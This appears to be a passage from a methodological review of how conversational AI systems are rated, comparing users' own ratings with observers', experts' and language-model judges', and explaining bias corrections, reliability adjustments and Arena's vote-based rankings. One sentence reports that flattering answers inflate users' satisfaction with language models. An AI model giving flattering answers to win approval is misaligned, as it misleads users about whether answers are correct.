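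When the chatbot, topic and length are all held constant, S is nearly the same for every conversation. Yet the ratings average 3.7 with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and nearly all of that spread must come from U, J, C and E. For comparison, the best and worst of the four chatbots that Finch and colleagues kept after their pilot differed by 0.8 points.

Ratings that cluster at the top of the scale also hide differences between conversations. Liang and colleagues report that, in several internal studies, Amazon's Alexa team found that users who gave multiple conversations the same score still had a clear order of preference among them.

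Payment may also raise scores. Ji and colleagues say that, in their experience, many crowdworkers give everything a high score because this gets them past the usual checks on careless work. Alexa customers aren't paid, but Liang and colleagues note that they also have no training and no particular reason to be careful.

Effort could affect a rating in either direction. If Maya spends twenty minutes getting a good menu from an assistant, she may value the menu more because she worked for it, or mark the assistant down for wasting her time. Gooding and Grefenstette found lower ratings for longer conversations, which suggests that annoyance is more common, at least in troubleshooting. But those conversations may have been long because the problems were hard.

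### Needs that come from a script

Many participants in these studies don't need anything from the chatbot. Like Smith and colleagues, Kulikov and Miller gave each person a short description of a character to play. In the Porsche conversation, the person's character wanted a Porsche, lay awake to watch the stars and was too short to reach the cookie jar.

Svikhnushina and Pu (2023), in *Approximating Online Human Evaluation of Social Chatbots with Prompting*, use 1,920 conversations between people and chatbots. Each person got an emotion and a matching situation to act out, such as feeling lonely or proud for a stated reason, and talked to four chatbots for six turns each. They then rated each chatbot on politeness, empathy, likability, repetitiveness and making sense, and gave it an overall score.

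A person who isn't lonely can still judge whether a reply sounds kind, but it is much less clear that they can judge whether it would comfort someone who is lonely. A lonely person might also press the point if the chatbot misses it. Someone who isn't lonely has no reason to, so their conversation is probably easier for the chatbot to handle.

A participant who judges their own scripted conversation also loses the advantage of knowing what the user needs, because the need is written on a card that an observer can read too. But only the participant has experienced waiting, rephrasing and being misunderstood.

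### Earlier examples

A judge's idea of a good reply depends on what they have seen. Psychologists call the influence of an early example or number *anchoring*. Santhanam and Shaikh suspected it in their own results.

In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) randomly assigned 77 crowdworkers to one of four versions of a rating task. Everyone rated 50 sets of replies from three chatbots for readability and coherence, using any numbers they liked. In two versions, workers also saw a human reply to the same context, marked 100. Workers rated the two qualities either together on one screen or separately. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation.

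| | No reference reply | Reference marked 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, questions together | 58.9 | 72.9 |
| Average rating, questions separate | 61.3 | 69.0 |
| Agreement on readability, together | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Agreement on readability, separate | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Agreement on coherence, together | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Agreement on coherence, separate | 0.15 | 0.73 |

The replies were the same in all four versions, so the reference raised the ratings by 8 to 14 points without any change in the chatbots. It also raised agreement in three of four cases. Some of that extra agreement may be genuine, because a good human reply gives workers an idea of what to look for. Santhanam and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the human reply from the effect of the number.

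These workers were observers, and they saw an explicit mark. A participant in a live test usually sees no reference or number, but talks to one chatbot before the others. Smith and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that the first system a person rates can influence later scores. Someone whose first chatbot talks nonsense may rate the second one higher than they otherwise would. Ji and colleagues shuffled the order, which spreads the effect evenly across the systems but doesn't remove it from each person's scores. Many participants today also have a strong assistant on their phone, and they probably judge a new one against it.

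### Why researchers still ask the user

Svikhnushina and Pu compare rating someone else's conversation to reviewing a restaurant after only reading other customers' reviews. They expect people's ratings of their own conversations to be more accurate and to better predict how a system will do in everyday use.

Users' judgments of their own conversations are useful when only they can tell whether a response met their needs. If Tom asks for help writing to his estranged brother, a reader can check that the letter is well written and polite, but only Tom can say whether it sounds like him and whether he would send it. An outsider would also have to guess whether an explanation made sense to the person who was confused, or whether a joke was funny to the person who wanted cheering up.

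Users know whether they enjoyed a conversation, but they usually don't know whether the answers were correct, just as Maya didn't know about the almonds on her list. People often ask about medicine or tax because they don't know the answer, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that the answer was right. Evaluations of today's language models have found that flattering answers make this problem worse.

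The advantage also depends on the user having a real need. Smith and colleagues suggest that unpaid users who want to talk to a system may have more natural conversations and give ratings that match their real interests. They add that such tests are harder to set up and repeat, and that what users want may differ from what the researchers hope to study.

### Estimating each person's offset

If participants' ratings are useful but some people score higher than others, a researcher can try to estimate and subtract each person's tendency. Kulikov and Miller did this with conversations between 41 people and a single trained chatbot that chose its words in one of three ways. Greedy search takes the most likely next word every time. Beam search keeps several partial replies going and picks the best at the end. Iterative beam search, their own method, runs beam search repeatedly while avoiding replies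 it has already explored. Each person talked for at least five or six turns and gave the conversation an overall score from 1 to 4. They collected about 50 conversations for each search method and about 50 more with a human partner.

They assume that the score person j gives to system i comes from a normal distribution with a variance of 1:

S_ij ~ N(M_i + B_j, 1)

M_i is the system's underlying score, and B_j is the person's offset, called annotator bias. Neither can be observed directly, so a program estimates both together from all the scores.

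Suppose Maya gives system A a 2 and system B a 3, and Tom talks only to B and gives it a 4. The plain averages are 2 for A and 3.5 for B, a gap of 1.5. But only Maya has tried both, and her scores differ by 1. Tom's 4 could mean that B is better than she thought, or that Tom is generous. If the correction gives each person their own offset, Tom's rating can't widen the gap, and the estimate stays at 1. Kulikov and Miller also assume in advance that extreme scores and offsets are unlikely, which would make the estimated gap slightly smaller.

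| | Average score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 2.56 | 2.30 |
| Beam search | 2.67 | 2.70 |
| Iterative beam search | 2.80 | 2.67 |
| Human partner | 3.62 | 3.37 |

The correction reverses the ranking of the two kinds of beam search, but each corrected score has an uncertainty of about 0.25, so neither ranking is very reliable. The correction also widens the gap by which greedy search trails beam search from 0.11 to 0.40, which is the more useful change.

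B_j is a single number for a person who both held the conversation and scored it, so it is the sum of their effect as a user (U) and their effect as a judge (J). Kulikov and Miller cite three people whose average scores for greedy search clearly differed as evidence of annotator bias. But those people also had different conversations, so the one with the lowest average may have been a harsh judge or may have asked the questions that greedy search handles worst. This hardly matters for ranking systems, because the researcher wants to remove both U and J anyway. It would matter a lot to anyone who used B_j to decide which workers to drop as unreasonable.

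The formula also gives each person the same offset for every system. If a demanding user marks greedy search down by a point but doesn't mark down the human partner, a single B_j can't represent both.

### Cleaning up users' ratings

Liang and colleagues wanted to know which of Gunrock's conversations had gone badly, so that its developers could improve it. That requires an accurate score for each conversation, which averaging over many users doesn't provide.

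Liang and colleagues gave an expert 50 conversations that users had rated 5, and the expert rated 27 of them 4 or lower. The expert may simply have been stricter than the users, so this result alone shows little. A second comparison avoids that problem. Two researchers with experience of conversational systems read about 400 pairs of conversations and judged which one in each pair would make a user more likely to come back. They agreed well (kappa 0.83). Liang and colleagues then checked how often the two researchers preferred the conversation with the lower user rating.

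| Gap between the two users' ratings | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts preferred the lower-rated one | 45% | 38% | 22% | 16% |

When two users' ratings differed by one point, the experts disagreed with them almost as often as they would have by chance. When one user gave 1 and the other 5, the experts agreed with the ratings about five times out of six. So users' ratings reflect something outsiders can see, but small differences between ratings mean very little.

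Liang and colleagues describe the users' ratings as extremely noisy. Part of the reason is that a different user rated each conversation in a pair, so the gap between the ratings includes the difference in the users' leniency. An expert who reads both conversations applies the same leniency to each, so it cancels out. Even if users and experts valued exactly the same things, they would often disagree, because a generous user might give a 5 to the worse conversation and a strict user a 4 to the better one. Some of the remaining disagreement could come from things the users knew and the experts didn't. This can't be distinguished from carelessness in the data, because each conversation has only one rating from its user.

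The team then trained a program, CMADE, to pick the better of two conversations. It first learned to tell real conversations from ones in which the researchers had swapped a line at random. Next, they replaced each user's rating with the average rating of the most similar conversations and trained the program on these averages. Finally, they used a method from game theory to find and remove conversations whose ratings seemed to mislead the program. On new pairs, the program agreed with the experts 89.2% of the time.

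Averaging users' ratings across similar conversations brings the scores closer to outside experts' judgments. That is an improvement if the experts are right, and it may be what a developer looking for broken conversations wants. But averaging assumes that similar conversations give users a similar experience. If two people have nearly the same chat about a film, and one is delighted because she had been trying to remember its title for weeks, averaging treats her delight as noise. The averaged scores are therefore not a better measurement of what the users felt.

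### A chatbot that talks nonsense

The organisers of ConvAI2, a 2018 chatbot competition, discarded its live ratings because they found many of the conversations senseless, offensive or contrary to the instructions.

Ji and colleagues tried to make such ratings dependable while keeping the same person as user and judge. They recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker talked to six chatbots in random order, writing at least ten messages to each. After each conversation, the worker rated their agreement with seven statements from 0 to 100, such as that the chatbot was fun or that it kept repeating itself.

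Five of the six chatbots were real. The sixth gave replies picked at random from other conversations, with some words replaced by words from elsewhere. Any attentive person should rate it lower than the others. If a worker's ratings of the nonsense chatbot weren't significantly lower than their ratings of the other five, Ji and colleagues discarded all of that worker's data. A worker who gives everything 100 fails this check but passes the usual one, which asks workers to rate an item known to be good. The check also doesn't require workers to agree with one another, which would be unreasonable when they have had different conversations.

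Of 249 workers, 173 passed. Those who failed spent slightly longer on each conversation, about 7.0 minutes compared with 6.5, so screening by time wouldn't have identified them. Some may have been attentive but had poor conversations with the real chatbots, several of which were weak.

Ji and colleagues then standardised each worker's scores by subtracting that worker's average and dividing by their standard deviation. If Maya gives three chatbots 40, 50 and 60, and Tom gives them 70, 80 and 90, both sets become −1, 0 and 1. Like the correction by Kulikov and Miller, this removes U + J together, but it also removes differences in how much of the scale workers use.

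To see whether the results would hold, the team repeated the study with 248 workers, of whom 139 passed. The ten chatbots' overall scores in the two runs had a correlation of 0.969. The correlation was lower for some individual statements, down to 0.646 for whether it was obvious that the worker was talking to a chatbot. When they tested every pair of chatbots for a significant difference at the 5% level, the two runs led to the same conclusion for 82% of pairs.

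They also compared workers who had rated the same set of chatbots. Among those who passed the check, the most common correlation between two workers was between 0.6 and 0.7. Among those who failed, correlations were spread almost evenly over the whole range, as if the scores were random. Attentive workers therefore tend to agree about chatbots, but this isn't agreement about a conversation in the usual sense, because no two workers rated the same one.

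### Getting the same answer twice

A correlation of 0.969 is strong evidence that live ratings needn't be chaotic. It is weaker evidence that they measure the right thing.

Suppose three assistants deserve 3.0, 3.4 and 3.8 for how well they meet people's needs. Users add a point to the first for its cheerful manner, half a point to the second, and nothing to the third, which is rather dry. The average ratings are then 4.0, 3.9 and 3.8. Another thousand users would produce nearly the same averages, so the two runs would correlate almost perfectly, but both would rank the assistants in reverse order. Standardising the scores or estimating each person's offset wouldn't help, because the bonus belongs to the assistant, not to any one judge, and is therefore part of S in the sum.

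In the experiment by Santhanam and colleagues, showing workers a number on the screen was enough to bring their ratings closer together, so consistent ratings can have a doubtful cause. Workers who took less time than average also tended to agree more than those who took longer. The quick workers may have relied on the same obvious features, such as length or grammar.

The two runs by Ji and colleagues used the same website, the same seven statements and the same check, so a bias in any of these would appear in both. The ten chatbots also varied a lot in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get than among ten good assistants. A third run was a slightly harder test, because workers had to discuss a topic the researchers set. Its scores correlated at 0.984 with those of the first run. This suggests that letting people choose their own topic doesn't distort the ranking, although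 all three groups were paid to make small talk.

Ji and colleagues used the method to test whether a chatbot benefits from a *persona*, a few sentences that describe its supposed personality. When workers chose the topics, chatbots without a persona generally did as well or better. This is probably a reliable finding about what paid workers prefer in chats of about ten messages, mostly on subjects they like. Someone who talks to the same chatbot every evening for a month might have different preferences, and running the same study a fourth time wouldn't show whether they do.

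## Participants and observers rating the same conversations

Researchers can compare the two roles directly by taking conversations that participants have already rated and asking people who took no part to rate them on the same questions. These studies cover empathetic chatbots, cooking assistants, health coaching and a bus information line. Agreement between the two sets of scores ranges from almost none to nearly perfect, sometimes within a single study.

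### Four chatbots, rated twice

Several researchers, including Mina Lee and colleagues in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), had already argued that users' own ratings come closest to how a conversation felt. Svikhnushina and Pu cite this work but knew of no study that had tested the claim for chatbots by collecting ratings from both participants and observers. They therefore went back to the 1,920 conversations that participants had role-played with four chatbots and already rated. Half of the situations were happy and half unhappy.

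In October 2023, three Mechanical Turk workers per task read the transcripts and answered the same questions. Svikhnushina and Pu rejected 244 of the 964 submissions because the workers' speed or self-contradictory answers looked suspicious. The remaining 720 submissions make up 240 tasks, so each task must have covered eight conversations. Workers took 7.6 minutes per task on average, which leaves less than a minute per conversation for reading and answering.

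These observers agreed with one another barely more than they would by chance, as the low alphas in the first section showed. The table gives the correlation of the participants' scores with the observers' scores and with GPT-4's scores for the same transcripts. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's uses only their rank order.

| Correlation with participants | Human observers | GPT-4 |
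|---|---|---|
| Single conversations, Pearson | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Single conversations, Spearman | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| System averages, Pearson | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| System averages, Spearman | 0.61 | 0.83 |

The Pearson correlation of 0.97 is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, and the Spearman correlation of 0.61 is not statistically significant (p = 0.11). That p-value fits a calculation on eight points, which is what four chatbots in two kinds of situation would give. With so few points, one chatbot rated far from the rest can produce a high Pearson correlation by itself. Suppose users give four chatbots averages of 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 and 2.6, and observers give them 1.8, 1.7, 1.6 and 2.4. Both groups put the fourth chatbot far ahead, so Pearson's correlation is above 0.9. They rank the other three in opposite orders, so Spearman's is only 0.2. Something similar probably happened here, because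 the observers' ratings showed a significant difference for only one of the chatbots.

The observers also missed an effect of emotional tone. Participants rated the conversations differently in happy and unhappy situations, and the gaps between the chatbots depended on which it was. Neither effect was significant in the observers' ratings. Noisy scores make every effect harder to detect, but a rough check suggests that noise doesn't explain this result. The F statistic, which compares the variation a factor explains with the variation left over, was 258 for the choice of chatbot among participants and 85 among observers, about a third as large. If noise had shrunk the effect of tone in the same proportion, its F would have fallen from 43 to about 14, which would still be highly significant, but it fell to 0.87. The observers seem not to have registered the difference in tone, perhaps because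 pretended loneliness and pretended pride look similar when the person pretending is a stranger.

### How much of the gap is noise

If an observer's score depends heavily on who happens to be reading, it can't correlate strongly with anything, including the participant's score. Statisticians have a standard correction for this. It uses the *reliability* of a score, which is the share of its variation that would appear again with new judges. If one judge's reliability is α, the reliability of an average over k judges is

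kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

and the correlation that perfectly reliable scores would have is roughly

r / √(reliability of observers × reliability of participants)

Averaging ratings from several people helps a lot when single ratings are unreliable. Müller and colleagues had outsiders read 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. After adjusting for some raters being stricter than others, a single outsider's rating had a reliability of 0.30 for accuracy and 0.12 for humanness. Averaging about five outsiders raised these to 0.69 and 0.41, which matches the formula.

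Applying the correction to the chatbot study requires knowing how many observers' scores went into each correlation. Svikhnushina and Pu collected three per conversation but don't state that they averaged them. Their statistical tests suggest that they did. The tests on participants' and observers' scores both have 1,673 degrees of freedom, which is the number of scores minus the number of quantities the analysis estimates. One score for each of the 1,920 conversations, minus one for the overall average, seven for the combinations of chatbot and tone, and 239 for differences between the 240 tasks, gives exactly 1,673. Three separate scores per conversation would have given 5,033. So each conversation had a single observer score in these tests, presumably the average of three, and the correlations probably used the same scores.

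The alpha for overall quality was 0.11, so the average of three observers has a reliability of 3 × 0.11 / (1 + 2 × 0.11) = 0.27. That average correlated with the participants' ratings at 0.32. Dividing 0.32 by the square root of 0.27 gives 0.62, so a very large panel of such observers would correlate with the participants' ratings at about 0.62.

That figure depends on the value of alpha. With an alpha of 0.05, the corrected correlation would be 0.87, and with 0.20 it would be 0.49. The calculation also assumes that the participants' scores are perfectly reliable, which they can't be. If their reliability were 0.7, the corrected correlation would rise to about 0.74. One rating per conversation isn't enough to calculate their actual reliability, but it would have to be as low as 0.38 for the two groups to be measuring exactly the same thing. Noise therefore accounts for a large part of the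 gap between 0.32 and a perfect correlation, but probably not all of it.

The correction also affects how to interpret GPT-4's 0.59. Svikhnushina and Pu conclude that the model approximates users better than human readers do, which is true when the comparison is with three hurried readers. By the same formulas, ten readers would reach about 0.46 and about 90 would match GPT-4, so the model's main advantage may be consistency. GPT-4 also had instructions designed to approximate users' ratings, which Svikhnushina and Pu had developed in a 2023 paper that drew on the same conversations.

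Models can agree with human annotators more than the annotators agree with each other. Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026), in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, had language models play customers with assigned personalities who were booking hotels and restaurants. Human annotators read 175 pairs of these conversations and guessed which one the customer would have found more satisfying. Kappa was 0.337 between the annotators and two model judges, and 0.189 among the annotators. Because the customers were programs, they had no opinions to check the guesses against.

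### Observers who agree with one another and not with the user

Noise doesn't fully explain why observers and participants rate conversations differently, because observers can agree with one another and still disagree with participants. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) reports on TWIZ, an assistant that talked Alexa customers through recipes and household repairs. Over twelve months, users rated more than 5,000 conversations from 1 to 5. The team picked 100 of them, 20 at each rating, and three annotators rated the transcripts from the user's point of view. With 1 and 2 counted as negative and the rest as positive, the annotators agreed with one another 80% of the time and with the users 61% of the time. The rank correlation was 0.70 among the annotators and 0.24 between annotators and users.

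Ferreira and colleagues attribute this to stricter annotators, whose average rating was 2.7 against the users' 3.4. But the sample has 20 conversations at each rating, so its user average is exactly 3.0. The 3.4 appears to be the average of all the rated conversations, so the gap in the sample would be 0.3 points, less than half of what they report. A stricter standard would also have little effect on the correlation, because it lowers all the scores together.

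The users' ratings weren't random either. People who finished a task gave 4.17 on average, and people who never started one gave 3.05. But when Ferreira and colleagues compared the ratings with 39 measurable features of the conversations, such as how far the user got and how wordy they were, no correlation was higher than 0.26. Much of what influenced the ratings evidently left little trace in the log. For example, a transcript doesn't show whether the meal turned out well, or whether the customer gave a rating only to make Alexa stop talking.

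*Analyzing Differences in Subjective Annotations by Participants and Third-party Annotators* (Komatani, Takeda and Okada, 2023) used videos of people in Japan chatting with an on-screen character about topics such as travel and films. A hidden person, not a chatbot, chose the character's lines. Right after the chat, each of the 60 participants watched their own video and rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they had been enjoying each exchange. Five observers watched the same videos and rated the participants' enjoyment in the same way.

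The correlation between participants' own ratings and the observers' ratings averaged 0.43, ranging from 0.01 to 0.79 across participants. Some people evidently show their feelings more than others. In the wider set of 155 participants, the observers' ratings differed less from one another for people who described themselves as more agreeable (r = −0.26). Komatani and colleagues think agreeable people try harder to express their feelings in a way others can recognise.

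All 155 participants also answered 18 questions about the whole conversation, such as whether it was boring, awkward or friendly. The five observers answered the same questions, and their averages were consistent, with reliabilities between 0.81 and 0.88. The observers' averages had a correlation of 0.34 with the participants' averages.

Conversations with newer chatbots don't seem any easier for observers to rate. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025), 39 crowdworkers held 314 conversations with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, each about ten exchanges long. In half of them, the worker described an emotional experience of their own and the model sympathised. In the other half, the worker asked about a set topic, such as the piano. Workers rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how much they liked it, how consistent the system was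 and how similar its style was to theirs. Three observers then rated 96 of the conversations, again with low agreement (all alphas were below 0.25). The correlation between observers' and users' liking ratings was 0.35 for factual conversations and 0.14 for emotional ones.

The table applies the same correction to all four studies, leaving the participants' own unreliability aside.

| Study and what the judges rated | Observers with participants | Reliability of observers' average | Corrected |
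|---|---|---|---|
| Svikhnushina and Pu, overall quality | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Numaya and colleagues, liking, factual topics | 0.35 | below 0.50 | 0.49 or more |
| Komatani and colleagues, 18 questions | 0.34 | 0.81 to 0.88 | 0.36 to 0.38 |
| Ferreira and colleagues, satisfaction | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.26 |

The raw correlations are similar, between 0.24 and 0.35, but they are low for different reasons. In the first two studies, more observers or more careful ones would probably bring the scores much closer to the users'. In the last two, they would make almost no difference, because the observers already agreed with each other but not with the users. The formula was made for Pearson correlations, so the figures from rank correlations are approximate. If Ferreira and colleagues compared users with single annotators instead of their average, the last figure would be 0.29, which leads to the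 same conclusion. The annotators and users in that study could be judging the same thing only if less than a tenth of the variation in users' ratings were repeatable.

### What outsiders can judge and what they can't

Low agreement between participants and observers means little without knowing how well two observers agree on the same question. Finch, Finch and Choi (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, measured both. They returned to the 400 conversations between students and four chatbots from their earlier study, which the students had rated themselves. Three outside groups also rated the conversations: 32 professional crowdworkers, eight students from the same university and three chatbot developers. All used the same instructions and screens. (The team had easily found students to talk to chatbots, but few wanted a job that consisted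 only of reading.)

The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the ratings from 1 to 5.

| Quality | Participants and crowdworkers | Two crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Relevance | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Emotional understanding | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Engagingness | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Keeping the conversation moving | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Grammar | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Consistency | 0.20 | 0.36 |
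| Informativeness | 0.12 | 0.41 |

For the first five qualities, crowdworkers disagree with the participant hardly more than with each other, so being in the conversation seems to make little difference to those ratings. But on consistency and informativeness, crowdworkers agree with one another considerably more than with the participants. Whether a chatbot contradicted itself or told the user anything specific can be checked in the transcript. Finch and colleagues suggest that people outside the conversation judge these qualities better because they have no emotional reaction to it. A simpler possibility is that they have the text in front of them and no other task.

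The gap is surprisingly small for engagingness and emotional understanding, which the participant ought to judge best. The participants were students who had come to chat with whatever chatbot they were given, so they may have had few private needs or feelings for an outsider to miss. The alphas for pairs of crowdworkers also come from only 108 conversations, so small differences in the table aren't reliable.

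Numaya and colleagues found a similar split. In conversations on factual topics, observers' ratings of consistency predicted how much the user liked the conversation (0.47) better than the observers' own liking did (0.35). But users and observers did not agree on whether the chatbot's style was similar to the user's. The correlation between their ratings was 0.01 for factual topics and −0.28 for emotional ones, and correcting for noise cannot turn either into agreement.

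In one conversation about doing taxes, the chatbot kept saying things like "Ah, cutting it close, huh?" The user, who had begun rather formally, rated it 2 for similar style, while the three observers rated it 4, 4 and 5. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user noticed having to adapt to the chatbot, while the observers noticed that the two sounded alike by the end.

They also report that users' sense of a shared style correlated strongly with liking the conversation (0.75 for emotional topics and 0.67 for factual ones), while observers' sense of it did not (−0.19 and 0.19). The comparison is not entirely fair, because the first two correlations come from pairs of answers given by the same person in one sitting, and someone who enjoyed a conversation may well rate everything highly. The observers' correlations avoid that effect because they relate one group's answers to another's. To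 find out whether a shared style makes people like a chatbot, a researcher would have to look at the conversations in which Numaya and colleagues instructed the model to match the user's style or to avoid it.

Observers' answers to different questions also tend to move together. Komatani and colleagues found that the best single underlying score explained 79% of the variation in observers' answers to 18 questions, compared with 48% for participants. They conclude that observers mostly answered from a simple positive or negative impression, while participants drew on more complicated feelings. Müller and colleagues found the same pattern in outsiders' ratings of film recommendations. In both studies, however, the observers' answers were averaged over about five people, while the participants' answers were not averaged. Averaging cancels individual quirks that help make the answers to different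 questions differ, so it accounts for some of the gap between 79% and 48%. A fair comparison would use one observer at a time.

The choice of observer matters too. In *Substance over Style* (Srinivas, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 31 people each talked to five versions of a health coach built on Google's Gemini. From a list of common problems with sleep, fitness or habits, they chose whatever was closest to their own interests. Each participant rated all five of their conversations on 19 questions, and three professional coaches and a newer Gemini model rated the 155 transcripts. The table gives intraclass correlations with the users' ratings.

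| Questions about | Coaches, averaged | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Usability | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Working relationship | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Goal setting | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Encouraging motivation | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Here the human observers approximated the users' ratings better than the model did, clearly on two sets of questions and narrowly on a third, the reverse of the result with GPT-4 and the empathetic chatbots. The observers were three coaches, who knew what good coaching looks like and read all the conversations, whereas the Mechanical Turk workers who rated the chatbots had under a minute per conversation. Whether a language model approximates users better than people do therefore seems to depend a good deal on who the human observers are.

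In a study by Liu and colleagues, crowdworkers marked every acceptable reply as they chatted, and a small group of experts later went through 60 of those conversations again. The experts' agreement with the participants was between 0.44 and 0.51. This is high compared with the other results in this section, but the raters were judging a much narrower question, whether each reply was appropriate.

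Language models also judge what happened more accurately than what the user wanted. In Lubrano and colleagues' study of emotional intelligence, eleven models read the conversations and predicted the participants' notes on each turn. They were right about the observed behaviour in 83% to 86% of cases and about the preferred behaviour in 77% to 83%, and every model was less accurate on preferred behaviour.

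*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) compares a language model's scores for 65 emotional support conversations between two people with the participants' own ratings. The model's average score across eight qualities had a correlation of 0.17 with help-seekers' ratings of the supporter's empathy, 0.30 with their ratings of relevance, and 0.40 with supporters' ratings of their own relevance. The model's scores may agree more with supporters' ratings than with help-seekers', but with 65 conversations, the differences could easily be due to chance.

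### The case for asking experts instead

Ultes and colleagues compared users' and experts' running scores for the same bus-information calls and reached the opposite conclusion to Svikhnushina and Pu. They recommend expert ratings in general because these are similar enough to users' ratings, are cheaper to collect, and don't bother callers who only want bus times.

The researchers had hoped to use expert ratings to predict users' ratings. They trained five kinds of program on the experts' scores and tested them on the users' scores. The programs got 34% or 35% right on average across the five scores, where guessing would get 20%. Programs trained directly on users' scores got 36% to 50%, so the experts' scores left out something that users consistently responded to. Four of the five programs also predicted experts' scores more accurately than users' scores. The best got 55% for experts and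 50% for users.

Ultes and colleagues count this predictability in the experts' favour. But experts' ratings are bound to be easier for a program to predict, because experts and programs both work from the recording and the system's log. Komatani and colleagues make this point about their own field, where programs generally estimate observers' ratings of a person's enjoyment better than the person's own ratings. In their example, adding physiological signals improved the estimates of what people reported. A score may be easy to predict because it leaves out whatever the user didn't show.

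The rank correlation of 0.66 between users and experts is also higher than any in the table of corrected figures. The bus calls had one clear goal, and anyone could hear most failures, such as the system mishearing a stop. The scoring rules also helped, because both groups started every call at 5, so the scores of two judges who noticed only that a call was getting worse would correlate well. None of the chatbot studies gave their judges that common starting point.

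### From conversations to systems

Two of Amazon's 2018 reports on the Alexa Prize differ on how closely customers' and employees' ratings agree. According to Finch and colleagues, Ram and colleagues (2018) found a correlation of 0.93 between customers' average ratings of 15 chatbots and Amazon employees' average ratings of how engaging and coherent the chatbots were. Venkatesh and colleagues (2018) reported low agreement between customers and employees, without giving a figure. Finch and colleagues' description suggests that this second report is about individual conversations, where agreement can be low even if the chatbots' average ratings are closely correlated.

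Users and observers can rank chatbots in the same order even if they rarely agree about a single conversation, because averaging shrinks their differences. Suppose a user's rating of a conversation differs from an observer's for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, such as a bad mood or a private joke, and that these differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Over 480 conversations, the number per chatbot in Svikhnushina and Pu's study, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages is about 0.8 / √480 = 0.04 points. If the chatbots are half a point apart, both groups will put them in the same order.

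Observers' ratings from the DSTC9 competition show the same pattern. Crowdworkers read conversations between the systems and website visitors, and Svikhnushina and Pu found that the crowdworkers' agreement, measured by alpha, was around 0 for every quality. Yet the systems' average scores followed the average length of their conversations almost perfectly. Ratings can therefore produce an orderly ranking of systems even when they are nearly useless for identifying which conversations went badly.

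Participants and observers readily agree on which system is better when the difference is large. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), actors playing patients consulted either a medical chatbot called AMIE or a primary care physician. The actors rated AMIE significantly better on 24 of 26 aspects of the conversation, and specialist physicians who had not taken part in the consultations also rated it significantly better. The actors worked from prepared cases, so they had few needs of their own that the specialists couldn't see, but AMIE would probably have kept a lead that large with real patients too.

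Finch and colleagues compared chatbots that were closer in quality. For each pair of chatbots, they divided the difference between the two average scores by the spread of the individual scores to get a measure called Cohen's d. If students put one chatbot ahead of another by 0.5 on this measure and crowdworkers put it ahead by 0.3, the two groups differ by 0.2. Averaged over the six pairs of chatbots, the groups other than the developers rarely differed from each other by more than 0.2. The developers often differed from the rest by more than 0.4, mainly because they rated the chatbots further apart than anyone else did. There were only three developers, so this may reflect those individuals more than developers in general.

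The groups differed more when judges chose between two conversations than when they rated them from 1 to 5, so Finch and colleagues recommend ratings for anyone who wants results that don't depend on who the judges are. They consider the differences between the non-developer groups minor in practice. That seems right for overall quality, where the average gap between two chatbots was 0.36 for both the participants and the crowdworkers. But a difference of 0.2 is more than half of that gap, so it could still change the verdict on two chatbots of similar quality.

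The choice of judge did affect the consistency ratings. The average gap between two chatbots was 0.13 in the participants' ratings, 0.32 in the outside students' and 0.39 in the crowdworkers'. The behaviour labels from the earlier study separated five of the six pairs of chatbots on self-contradiction, which suggests that the four chatbots differed in consistency. A developer who relied only on the participants' ratings would instead conclude that they were about equally consistent.

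## User ratings in the evaluation of today's language models

The largest collection of participants' ratings comes from Arena, a website where anyone can put a question to two unnamed language models and vote for the better answer. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a university research project, later became LMArena, and announced its present name in January 2026. By that summer, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes. AI companies cite its rankings, so its voters' habits matter well beyond the site.

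### How a vote becomes a score

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, and Arena's *How It Works* describe the steps:

1. The user writes a prompt on any subject.
2. Arena picks two models, sends the prompt to both and shows the answers side by side without names.
3. The user votes for one answer, for "tie" or for "both are bad". Anyone who can't decide can write another message, and both models reply again.
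4. Arena reveals the models' names.
5. The user can start afresh or carry on with the same conversation.

One person therefore sets the question, receives the answers and marks them. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model then turns all the votes into a score R for each model. It assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

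A lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss, but the leads at the top are much smaller. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the rankings from the Chinese news site IT之家, covers the third week of November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503. By the formula, Gemini would win only about 53% of the votes between them in which the user picked a winner. The third model was 23 points ahead of the joint eighteenth.

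Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise comparison because a large crowd of voters could hardly share one grading standard. In a pairwise comparison, a hard question or a harsh voter also affects both models alike. The method doesn't remove the effect of tastes that voters share, so if most voters like long answers, models that write long answers will score higher.

### Mostly one question and one answer

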